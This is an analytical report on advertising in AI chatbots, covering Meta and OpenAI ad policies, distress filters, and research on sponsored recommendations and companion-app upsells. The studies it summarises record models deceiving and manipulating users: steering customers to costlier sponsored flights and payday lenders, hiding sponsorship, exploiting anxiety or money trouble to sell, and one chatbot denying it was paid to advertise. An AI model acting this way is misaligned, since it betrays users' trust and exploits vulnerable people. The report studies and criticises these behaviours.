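Since December 16, 2025, what people say to Meta AI, by text or voice, can influence the ads and posts they see across Meta's apps. The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads* explains that someone who discusses hiking may see more ads for hiking gear. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but they can't opt out of this use of their conversations, according to Nusca (2025) in *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*. Meta excluded conversations from before the start date, and the change did not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea at launch.

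Advertisers can benefit from these conversations without seeing them. An advertiser can ask Meta to find people likely to buy hiking boots, and Meta's system can use the conversations to identify those people.

Meta says it excludes conversations about health, religion, political views and sexual orientation from ad targeting. "Health" presumably includes mental health, but people often describe distress without mentioning an illness. A message about a divorce or an empty house could reveal much about someone's state of mind without falling into any of these categories. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) says it is unclear how Meta will enforce these exclusions. Women interviewed for that study worried that chatbot companies would use their questions about reproductive health to target ads.

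| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ad appears | Below the answer, with a label | Elsewhere on Meta's apps |
| What informs it | The current conversation and, with personalization on, past chats and memory | Conversations since December 16, 2025, along with Meta's other data |
| Promise on mental health | No ads near sensitive personal conversations | No use of conversations about health for ads |
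| Can users refuse? | Yes, by turning off personalization, accepting lower limits on the free plan or paying for Plus or Pro | No |

Ad placement affects how easily users can notice a filter's mistake. If ChatGPT shows an ad under a message about grief, the user can see the mistake and report it. If Meta's filter misses the same message, an ad for a meditation app may appear on Instagram two days later, and the user cannot tell whether the conversation caused it.

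Qiu and Mei report that Microsoft uses the whole conversation in a session to select ads for its Copilot assistant, and that Google can place ads in its AI-written search summaries. Anthropic has pledged to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

### How OpenAI's rule changed during 2026

OpenAI first promised to keep ads away from entire sensitive subjects, such as health and mental health. When it announced its ad test in January, Senator Ed Markey cited this promise in a letter asking how the company would protect users from manipulation. OpenAI repeated the promise in its February announcement, naming health, mental health and politics. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that OpenAI also excluded advertisers in dating, health, financial services and politics, though only "at this time".

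Both restrictions have since loosened. The changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) records seven revisions between April and November, of which these matter most here:

| Month in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Sensitive conversations stayed off limits. |
| July | It set out which health and finance products approved advertisers could promote, and in which countries. |
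| August | It permitted ads for legal services in the United States. |
| November | It gave more detail about the conversations in which it shows no ads. |

The April change matters most for people in distress. Under the February rule, the filter only had to detect that a message was about health, whether it asked how dental implants work or mentioned wanting to give up. Now the filter has to detect when a person is unwell or vulnerable, which is harder and leaves more room for error. The change is still defensible because the new rule is more precise, and someone comparing dental implants doesn't obviously need protection from a dentist's ad.

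OpenAI's current policy, dated November 20, rules out ads in conversations that involve significant mental-health distress, a suicide or self-harm crisis, or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It also covers grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing and serious financial hardship. Meta's list of topics is much shorter. OpenAI adds that a passing reference doesn't necessarily rule out ads, and that a fictional framing doesn't automatically permit them. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants presented her own troubles as those of a character in a book, and a user who does the same might therefore still be protected.

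Product rules also provide some protection. OpenAI bans ads for gambling, diet pills, debt settlement and health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". In the United States, it may approve ads for personal loans, credit cards, dietary supplements, health insurance, and consumer medical devices and apps. Therapy isn't among the listed health categories, but a sleep or mood app might qualify.

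OpenAI has changed these rules faster than its public assurances. By August the company had updated its February announcement three times, most recently to add countries, but had kept the original sentence about sensitive or regulated topics, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out. Anyone who read only the announcement would reasonably conclude that ChatGPT shows no ads in conversations about health, but that has not been the policy since April.

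As of early December 2026, OpenAI allows some ads in conversations about medical advice and accepts some health advertisers, but still bars ads from personal conversations about mental health. The company wrote in March that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. Those are averages over all users, so they can't show how the ads affect the small share who are in distress.

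### What Dots and Muse change

Both companies now also offer agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September to compete with Meta's Muse, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Expands Agentic One Dot At A Time* (2026). Dots can review a user's connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, 2026).

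Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. These subscribers shouldn't see ads in ChatGPT, because OpenAI shows them only on the free tier and the $8 Go plan. Meta's policy covers interactions with its AI generally, which seems to include Muse, but the company doesn't appear to have published a separate rule on whether information Muse collects can inform ads.

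An agent could make filtering harder, because it may find signs of distress that the user never mentioned, such as a weekly psychiatrist appointment in a calendar or a pharmacy receipt in an inbox. A filter that checks only what people type would miss both.

### What a filter has to do

A filter starts by classifying the conversation. OpenAI considers the subject, whether it is central to the discussion, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. The classifier probably produces a score and applies a threshold, like the mood classifiers described earlier. A lower threshold catches more people in distress but also blocks more ads in harmless conversations. OpenAI doesn't publish the classifier's error rates.

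Next, the system has to act on the result. ChatGPT can show no ad. Meta isn't showing an ad at that moment, so it must keep the conversation out of the data its ad system uses later.

Finally, the operator has to decide what data to keep. To block an ad because Maya sounds hopeless, the system must label her conversation as sensitive, and that label is information about her mental health. Discarding the label immediately protects her best. But an operator that keeps no records can't easily check how often its filter fails, so it might reasonably store a sample of conversations for testing, as long as the ad system can't access them.

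OpenAI specifies where ads can appear, but neither its ad policy nor its help page states whether a conversation without ads can still influence an ad in a later one. Users can delete their ad data, which OpenAI then removes from its servers within 30 days, but this doesn't delete their chats. To keep those chats from influencing future ads, users have to turn off either the setting for past chats and memory or personalization altogether.

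Commercial incentives partly support the filter. Most brands don't want their ads to appear under a message about suicide, and OpenAI's help page for advertisers presents the safeguards partly as a way to protect brands. Some advertisers can also list phrases they want their ads to avoid. But this incentive is weakest when a user's distress suggests they might buy the advertiser's product. For example, the maker of a sleep app may want its ads to appear in a conversation about lying awake with worry, which a furniture shop would have good reason to avoid.

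### Distress that a filter can miss

People often express distress indirectly. Someone might write that the house has been quiet since March and ask for dinner recipes for one. A human reader would probably suspect a death or a separation, but the request is about cooking, the subject OpenAI used to illustrate a suitable ad.

A 2025 study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide suggests that indirect wording is a problem. According to Fortune (2025), the chatbots' answers varied on high-risk questions that were slightly more indirect, and ChatGPT consistently answered some that co-author Ryan McBain thought it should have treated as warning signs. The study tested answers rather than ads, and the models have changed since. An ad filter could also do better than the chatbot by blocking ads in all uncertain cases.

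A proxy is an innocuous signal that reveals an excluded one, and questions about sleep or debt can both serve as proxies for depression. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's users are depressed, and that in a given month 60% of them ask about sleep, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 60 depressed people and 180 others would ask about it:

60 ÷ (60 + 180) = 25%

In this invented example, an advertiser targeting people who ask about sleep would reach an audience in which the share of depressed people is two and a half times their share of all users, without using any information about depression. OpenAI selects ads partly on "expected relevance and outcomes", so its system could learn to use such proxies by itself. Strümke and colleagues describe this risk.

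Blocking every proxy for distress would remove many harmless ads. Most people who ask about mattresses or credit cards are not in distress, and some people in distress would benefit from a better mattress. OpenAI's policy sets the threshold at "serious financial hardship" and "a sensitive health condition", so the software has to determine whether a missed card payment or a month of bad sleep is serious enough.

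An ad can also appear before the user mentions a mental-health problem. Maya might ask which herbal teas help with sleep, see an ad for one, and only then write that she has felt hopeless since losing her job. Even if the filter classified her first message correctly, the ad is now part of a conversation about despair. The filter can block further ads once she discloses more, but she has already seen the first one. Checking several turns helps only with what she has already written, so an operator that wanted to reduce this risk would have to delay ads until the subject of the conversation was clearer.

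An assistant's memory can let a sensitive conversation influence the ads in a later one, even if the filter blocked ads during the first. Suppose ChatGPT shows Maya no ads while she describes her trouble sleeping, but stores a note about it. A week later she asks what color to paint her bedroom, and an ad for a sleep app appears below the answer. The ad complies with the rule because the conversation about paint isn't sensitive, but the reason for it may be something she said in distress. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that this happens or that its system prevents it. Maya could avoid the risk by using Temporary Chat, which doesn't use or update memory and shows no ads, but she would have to choose it before starting the conversation.

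Meta shows every ad informed by a conversation later and somewhere else, so a classification mistake could affect what someone sees long after the conversation ends.

### What outsiders have tested

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an outside audit of how well either company's ad filter recognizes mental-health conversations. Researchers and companies have studied related questions, but their results are easy to overinterpret.

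The largest academic study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, appeared in August. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, and ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, all clearly separate from the answers.

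Accounts to which the researchers had assigned a lower median household income were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000. If that pattern held across the whole range, an account assigned $30,000 more would have 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the odds. The researchers couldn't tell why. The result suggests that any failures of the filter might fall more heavily on people with less money, who are also less able to afford a plan without ads, but it doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people.

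SE Ranking, a company that sells software for tracking ads, submitted 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT in July and found ads on 25.94% of them. The rate for healthcare prompts was slightly higher, at 28.69%. These were commercial queries about healthcare rather than personal conversations about illness, and since April OpenAI has allowed ads beside many such queries. As Search Engine Journal explains, the healthcare rate is therefore not evidence that the filter failed.

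SE Ranking also found that in 14.35% of cases, the ad was no closer in meaning to its own prompt than to a randomly chosen one. This suggests that the system doesn't always match ads well to conversations, although some advertisers may have bid on broad subjects. A filter has a harder task than ad matching if it must recognize grief in a request for recipes.

Tests of a related system, OpenAI's alerts to parents, are more worrying. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no alerts arrived. Alerts can fail for reasons that don't apply to ads, such as a high threshold meant to avoid alarming parents unnecessarily. The accounts also simulated teenage users, to whom OpenAI shows no ads. Still,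 the result is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's systems reliably act on even explicit disclosures.

Human reviewers are unlikely to correct the software's mistakes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Ads also appear within seconds, before anyone could read the conversation.

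DeepAI, a smaller chatbot company, has weaker restrictions. In March, reporters at The Capitol Forum entered sensitive prompts into its chatbot and received ads that closely followed the prompts' wording. Haley Hinkle, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said the resemblance would make it harder for a child to tell the ads from the chat.

*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, doubts that a language model can reliably identify sensitive topics among billions of personal questions, and suggests that regulators require independent audits. The doubt is reasonable, but a filter can be useful without being perfect, and models are improving. *Monetizing Intelligence* argues that a more capable model can make ads more valuable because it can better infer what a user wants, and the same ability should help a filter recognize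 distress. The case for audits is stronger, since outsiders have no reliable way to tell how well OpenAI's filter works.

### A hypothetical miss rate

A small error rate can affect many people on a service as large as ChatGPT. The following hypothetical example assumes 900 million weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT had in early 2026, and uses OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.15% for conversations that indicate suicidal planning or intent. The 2% miss rate is invented because OpenAI hasn't published a real one.

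900,000,000 × 0.15% = 1,350,000 people
1,350,000 × 2% = 27,000 people a week

If all of them were eligible for ads and the system had an ad ready for each, a filter that worked 98% of the time would still let 27,000 people a week see an ad during such a conversation. With today's 1.2 billion users, it would be 36,000.

The actual number could be much lower. Some of these people are under 18, pay for an ad-free plan or live where OpenAI doesn't show ads, and most conversations don't include an ad. Lurie and her colleagues collected about one ad for every 35 conversations. If the same rate applied to the conversations the filter missed, and each person had one such conversation, about 770 people a week would see an ad.

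It could also be higher. If someone has five such conversations in a week and the filter's errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss rises from 2% to almost 10%. OpenAI's policy also covers far more than suicidal planning. If 3% of users (another invented figure) discussed grief, loneliness or another protected subject in a given week, a 2% miss rate would leave 540,000 people unprotected, though fewer would see an ad because ads appear rarely.

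OpenAI could reduce misses by blocking ads more readily. When a chatbot is too cautious to answer a question, the user goes without the answer. McBain thought Google's Gemini might have "gone overboard" because it tended to avoid even basic statistical questions about suicide. Wrongly blocking an ad, however, takes very little from the user and only a small amount of revenue from the operator. At $1 billion a year in ad revenue, wrongly withholding one ad in every hundred would cost OpenAI about $10 million. If OpenAI puts users' trust ahead of revenue, as it says it does, it can afford a cautious filter.

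An outside audit of ChatGPT would be feasible. Researchers could write conversations that clearly fall under OpenAI's policy, run them from simulated accounts and count the ads. If the filter missed 2% of the conversations and one in 35 of those missed had an ad, they would need about 5,300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ad. Lurie and her colleagues ran 24 times as many. If the conversations also included a commercial request, and ads appeared as often as they did in SE Ranking's test, about 600 would be enough.

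Auditing Meta would be harder, because its ads appear later and draw on many other signals. Researchers would need two groups of otherwise identical accounts, only one of which discussed distress with Meta AI, and would have to compare the ads each group saw over the following weeks. Even if the ads clearly differed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the filter had missed a conversation about depression or had correctly allowed one about sleep.

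## What chatbots do when told to promote products

People can ignore the labeled ads below ChatGPT's answers and still use the advice. They can't do this with a sponsored recommendation, because the chatbot suggests the product in its own words and the company's payment to the operator changes the advice itself.

A single sentence in a chatbot's system prompt can be enough to make it promote a product. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which users normally can't see. If a user asks why she wakes at four every morning, a chatbot would ordinarily describe common causes and treatments. If the operator has also told it to favor a certain sleep app, the same answer may steer her toward that app, and she can't tell which parts the sponsor influenced. A filter that decides whether to place an ad under a finished answer wouldn't prevent this, because the promotion is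 already in the answer.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have documented a mental-health chatbot promoting products because it was told to. Researchers have instead told general-purpose models to do so and recorded what the models recommend, mostly to imaginary customers buying ordinary things.

### The expensive flight to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. A simulated customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to choose between two flights. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from an airline that sponsored the site, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at these prices it would usually have cost more than twice as much.

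The instruction was mild enough that a model could suggest the cheap flight without disobeying. In one version, the researchers asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, and in another they mentioned company guidelines that recommended favoring them. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before answering). They chose the sponsors at random, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

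Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed wealthy, such as neurosurgeons, and 49% of the time to those who seemed less wealthy, such as fast-food workers. In a further test, models still recommended the expensive flight 31.5% of the time even when the customer couldn't afford either option.

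An operator might try to prevent this by also telling the chatbot to act only in the customer's best interests. That instruction lowered the rate for many models but often raised it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, sometimes to over 90%. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. An operator would have to test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

### How models weigh the customer against the company

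To separate the customer's interests from the company's, the researchers varied the customer's wealth and the commission the site would earn. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price)

The function σ turns the total into a probability. The number α represents the model's general lean toward the sponsor, β measures how much the model responds to the customer's extra cost as a share of their wealth, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's commission.

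Suppose the flights cost $600 and $1,400. The extra $800 is 16% of one customer's $5,000 in wealth and 0.4% of another's $200,000. At a 10% commission, the company earns $140 when either customer buys the expensive flight. A model with a high β would recommend that flight much less often to the poorer customer. A model with a high γ would recommend it more often if the commission rose to 20%.

Most models responded more consistently to the customer's costs than to the company's commission. After the researchers put both on a comparable scale, GPT-5.1 with reasoning had a β of 0.81 for the customer's costs and a γ of 0.35 for the commission. Gemini 3 Pro had 2.57 and 0.01, so the size of the commission barely affected the model.

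In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on twelve models and found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its recommendations by only a few percentage points, whereas raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80 points. They also report that GPT-3.5's general lean toward the sponsor, 0.81, nearly matched the original 0.86. The match is probably a coincidence, because the original figure appears to be a probability, while theirs is in log-odds, where 0.81 corresponds to a probability of about 0.69.

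The models follow a hint to favor a sponsor but hold back when the customer would clearly pay too much. They therefore don't seem to be calculating how to maximize the company's profit. This restraint gives customers some protection against high prices, but it may do much less to protect someone with depression from spending three months on an app that doesn't work.

### Leaving out the sponsor

In a second test, the customer asked to book a specific flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But Grok described the sponsored flight more favorably than the customer's choice about 96% of the time.

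Models usually gave the flight's price but not the reason they suggested it. On average, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. The figure was 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The system prompt contained no instruction to hide or disclose the sponsorship, so many models seem to omit it by default.

These percentages depend heavily on which model researchers use to score the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies. One found hidden sponsorship in 5% of them, while the other two found it in 33% and 34%. Even on the simpler question of whether a reply had recommended the sponsored flight, the rates ranged from 47% to 71%. It seems safe to conclude that models often promote sponsors and often don't disclose the sponsorship, but the exact rates are less reliable.

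### Payday loans for people in trouble

The test that most resembled exploiting users' distress involved payday lenders, which offer small, short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt named two lenders and instructed the model to promote them when it judged this "necessary for the user's benefit". The simulated users couldn't pay for rent, a car repair or a younger brother's insulin, or had just gambled away their life savings.

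GPT-5.1 suggested the lenders 71% of the time. Of the ten models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did (0% to 1%). All the others exceeded 60%, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% in some conditions.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
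| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The middle column counts only replies that brought up a sponsored flight, and some of its figures are averages of the published conditions.

A model's behavior in one test did not reliably predict its behavior in another. When users asked for help with a math problem, GPT-5.1 solved it without ever mentioning the study services that sponsored the chatbot. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned them in 25% of its answers, but in a separate test it almost entirely avoided promoting payday lenders. A company that tested models only on harmless products like study services could easily choose the wrong one.

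The loan rates don't measure how strongly the replies recommended borrowing. A payday loan may be better than going without insulin, and listing a loan as a last resort would be less troubling than presenting it as the obvious solution. But the instruction asked for promotion only when it would benefit the user, and it is hard to see how a payday loan would benefit someone who had just lost everything gambling.

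Maier and colleagues found even higher rates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and ten models with downloadable weights did so in 958 of 1,000. However, they counted every reply containing certain words, including "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this error rate was below 2%, but that sample is too small to show it. Even if none of the 30 contained an error, the true rate could be almost 10%.

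### A request that removes the effect

In the flight test, Maier and colleagues also tried adding a short request to the customer's message. The most effective request asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then choose the cheapest acceptable flight. It was at most 30 tokens (words or word fragments) long.

With this request, the ten models with downloadable weights recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%. The two OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel advisor worked less well, and the ten models still recommended the sponsored flight about 20% of the time.

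The successful request asked for a table and also told the model to choose by price. The result therefore shows that models will follow a customer's explicit rule over an operator's mild preference, but not that a table alone makes their advice neutral.

The researchers make an exception for harmful products, arguing that someone in financial distress isn't in a position to compare offers. This is plausible, but they tested their requests only on flights, so the study doesn't show whether a similar request would have stopped the models from promoting payday lenders.

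Someone in distress seems unlikely to write such a request. They would have to suspect that the chatbot had a sponsor and realize that the conversation might lead to a purchase. Maya asked why she wakes at four, and she has no reason to think about products until the chatbot mentions an app. She would also need a rule for choosing. Price works for two similar flights, but not for insomnia, where the cheapest response is to do nothing. She also couldn't learn from a table of apps whether she needs an app or a doctor.

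Maier and colleagues consider teaching people to ask for comparisons to be the strongest remedy they measured. That may be true for travelers, but among people seeking emotional support, this training would probably help those who are calm and well-informed more than those who most need protection.

### When customers say they are anxious

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use a customer's distress to make a sale. The test scenarios covered 540 everyday decisions in areas including health, wellness and insurance. In one, an airline customer can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher.

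The researchers first asked each of 15 models which option it preferred when it had no sales goal. They then gave it the goal of getting the customer to choose the other option. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" and "I feel calm about this and can take my time." The researchers counted a model as targeting distress if the goal led it to use the customer's anxiety as a reason to accept the offer more often than it used the customer's calmness.

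When told to promote products, 14 of the 15 models tested pushed the operator's choice. Among the nine models with downloadable weights, the share of replies doing so rose from 13.9% without a promotional goal to 54.1% with one. Twelve of the 15 used customers' distress or money trouble to argue for the product. In the nine downloadable models, the goal raised the rate of such arguments by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. These differences were about 20 points in the newest Gemini model tested.

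With anxious customers, the models typically promised emotional relief, a sales pitch that could easily pass for support in a therapy chat. They exploited loneliness no more often than its opposite, but when they did exploit it, their most common tactic was to present the chatbot as someone the customer could rely on.

These results seem to conflict with the flight test, in which most models promoted the sponsor less often to poorer people. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. A request to favor certain airlines leaves the model free to consider what the customer can afford, whereas an instruction to get someone to accept a voucher encourages the model to use the customer's circumstances to persuade them. An operator's wording could therefore determine whether disclosing distress protects the user or is used to sell to them.

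GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models tested, pushed the operator's choice in no more than 2.1% of replies under any instruction. This is good evidence that developers can build models that resist such instructions. It also means the high rates for GPT-5.1 and other older models may be a poor guide to how OpenAI's current models behave.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect exploitation from the conversation alone. Software trained for the task identified exploitative replies with 83% accuracy when it could read both sides of the conversation. It was much harder to tell whether an operator had ordered the sales pitch. When the operator told the model to hide its goal, the same kind of software did little better than guessing unless its training had included hidden goals. A user would therefore have trouble proving from a transcript that a sponsor was behind the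 pitch.

The customers were scripts that each sent one message, and nobody measured whether real people would have followed the advice. Models did most of the labeling, though human reviewers mostly agreed with the labels that both judges chose.

### Whether people notice and trust woven-in ads

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, tested how people respond to ads in a chatbot's answers. The researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. It inferred users' interests and personalities from their messages, picked a related product and worked it into the answer. The researchers told 179 American adults that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used it for about half an hour for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored"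 link.

Most participants who were shown ads noticed brand names, but many didn't recognize them as advertising. One participant thought LinkedIn and Coursera had appeared because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources, which made the answers seem better researched. About half of the participants who were shown the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and no more than four clicked it.

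Participants who saw unlabeled ads from GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than those who used the same model without ads. Labeling the ads lowered those ratings. Each group had only about 30 people, so the differences are uncertain, but there is no sign that the unlabeled ads made people trust the chatbot less. Participants' opinions changed when the researchers asked about advertising directly, and some called it manipulative.

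About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the ads or asked it to remove them. One reported asking whether someone was paying it to advertise, and it answered no. Such a denial is a particular problem in emotional support, because a worried user would most naturally check by asking the chatbot.

The study measured opinions more than choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested choices by letting 2,012 frequent readers pick an e-book to receive. The researchers designated a fifth of the catalog as sponsored at random, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average. They compared a search engine with chatbots running on five leading models:

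| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Reported products that were really sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an average accuracy score, in which people who reported no bias scored zero. Listing sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the influence came from what the chatbot wrote. Even when participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% chose a sponsored book.

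Readers weren't obviously worse off. They could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned which books had sponsors, the share keeping their choice fell by only about five percentage points. But one novel is often as good as another, and a reader who picks a dull one loses little. Someone who chooses a poor treatment on a chatbot's advice may lose months before looking for a better one.

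### What chatbots recommend when nobody pays

Chatbots can recommend commercial products without having a sponsor, so researchers need to know what models recommend without payment before they can judge whether payment changes mental-health advice. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed baseline in *Curbside Chatbots*. They gave 41 models 19 written cases, each presented from the viewpoints of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and collected 35,055 responses. The models had no system prompt or sponsor.

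Much of the advice was conventional. In the chronic insomnia case, 92% of responses to general questions or questions about therapy recommended cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia, a structured treatment that changes sleep habits and beliefs about sleep. If a sponsored chatbot suggested an app to Maya without mentioning this treatment, the omission might matter more than the promotion.

The models used brand names more often with patients than with clinicians. When they named the antidepressant sertraline, they included its best-known brand name, Zoloft, in 35% of responses to patients and 17% of responses to clinicians. For aripiprazole, an antipsychotic sold as Abilify, the figures were 37% and 13%.

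Patients may know the brand names better. The models often gave the generic name as well, and using a brand name isn't the same as recommending the more expensive version. The comparison is also weaker because the clinicians' messages always named the condition, while most of the patients' messages only described symptoms. Still, a manufacturer benefits when patients learn its brand name, even if it pays the chatbot company nothing.

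When asked about apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm, two popular meditation apps, in all 19 cases and ranked one of them first in seven. One case described someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier. Models recommended Calm in 84% of responses when asked about apps, but in only 1.1% when asked simply what to do. Flathers and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects the apps' prominence in training data or marketers' efforts to influence AI models.

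Asking a chatbot for general advice is therefore a better test for hidden sponsorship than asking it for an app. A chatbot that recommended Calm to 84% of grieving people who asked for an app would be behaving as unsponsored models already do. But if it recommended Calm to a quarter of those who asked only for general advice, something about the chatbot would probably have changed, possibly because of sponsorship.

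*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to a distressed user who already wants to buy something, with no sponsor involved. The scripted user describes a day so hard it felt like dying, complains that people treat a 30-year-old as too old, and then asks which luxury item would look impressive. GPT-5.4 helped with the purchase in 74 of 100 sessions and Grok 4.1 in 98, although both usually added that it wouldn't solve the problem. Claude 4.6 never did, and asked about the user's situation instead.

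Lee's 100 sessions are closer to one observation repeated than to 100 different conversations, because Lee sent the same messages each time and set the models' randomness to its minimum. Lee also counts practical help as a failure, though an adult who has had a bad day may reasonably want advice about a bag. But if some models readily help a distressed person shop, a sponsor would only have to influence which product they name.

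### From flights to therapy

None of these studies recruited people because they were in distress. The studies with sponsors and real participants involved ordinary tasks, and the ones that involved distress used scripts:

| Study | Who took part | Distress | Sponsor or sales goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Scripted customers | Money trouble in the loan test | Yes |
| Maier and colleagues | Scripted customers | Money trouble in the loan test | Yes |
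| Jiang and colleagues | Scripted customers | One sentence about anxiety, money or another difficulty | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 179 US adults | Not studied | Yes |
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 e-book readers | Not studied | Yes |
| Flathers and colleagues | Scripted clinicians, caregivers and patients | Mental-health conditions and grief | No |
| Lee | Scripted users | Acute distress and shame | No |

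The basic finding from flight booking probably applies to therapy too. A short instruction changed the advice of many models from different companies, and Jiang and colleagues found the same effect across a dozen kinds of decision. There is no obvious reason a sleep app would be an exception.

The percentages don't carry over to mental health, where models may be more careful than they are with travel. In the unpaid audit, models advised patients and caregivers to consult a professional in 95% of responses, and a sponsor's instruction would have to counter that tendency. GPT-5.1 also treated study services and payday lenders differently, which shows how much the results depend on the product and the situation.

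Other differences could make biased recommendations a bigger problem in therapy chatbots. In the flight test, the model could see both prices, and the better choice was obvious. A model recommending a mood app may have no reliable evidence about whether it works, so it may be more likely to favor the sponsor's. Therapy conversations can also continue for months, with many chances to mention a product, whereas most of these tests involved a single reply. The operator could also train the model to favor a product instead of using a system prompt, but Wu and colleagues didn't test training.

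Researchers could fill much of this gap without involving anyone who is unwell by rerunning the mental-health audit with one added sentence asking the models to favor Calm. In the case of the bereaved spouse, about 4 of 369 responses (1.1%) recommended Calm without that sentence. If adding it raised the rate to 10%, about 37 responses would recommend Calm, a difference too large to be due to chance.

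## How companion apps sell to attached users

A companion app can make money from a user's loneliness without a sponsor by selling extra messages, romantic features or a companion that remembers the user. Many who pay think the price is fair. The worry is that the app encourages an attachment, charges for continuing it, and makes the offer when the user finds it hardest to refuse.

### From free chat to paid upgrade

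A companion app may let users chat for free at first, and they may reveal a lot about themselves before their first conversation. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) report in *Playing Games with My Heart* that Replika's sign-up, for example, includes a long survey about users' desires and mental health. In November 2025, they went through five of the most popular companion apps, from creating an account to canceling a paid subscription.

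Characters in the apps tended to claim a connection with the user very soon after the first exchange. Replika, Linky and Paradot also track the relationship in levels, and reaching a new level unlocks features such as more "intimacy". Some users become attached to Replika in as little as two weeks, according to a 2023 study described in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025).

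All five companion apps studied revealed that some features cost money only after users had started using them. In Paradot, a researcher learned that the character was forming memories, clicked to see them and got a pitch to upgrade. Replika put the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, so users decided whether to pay while their companion appeared to look on.

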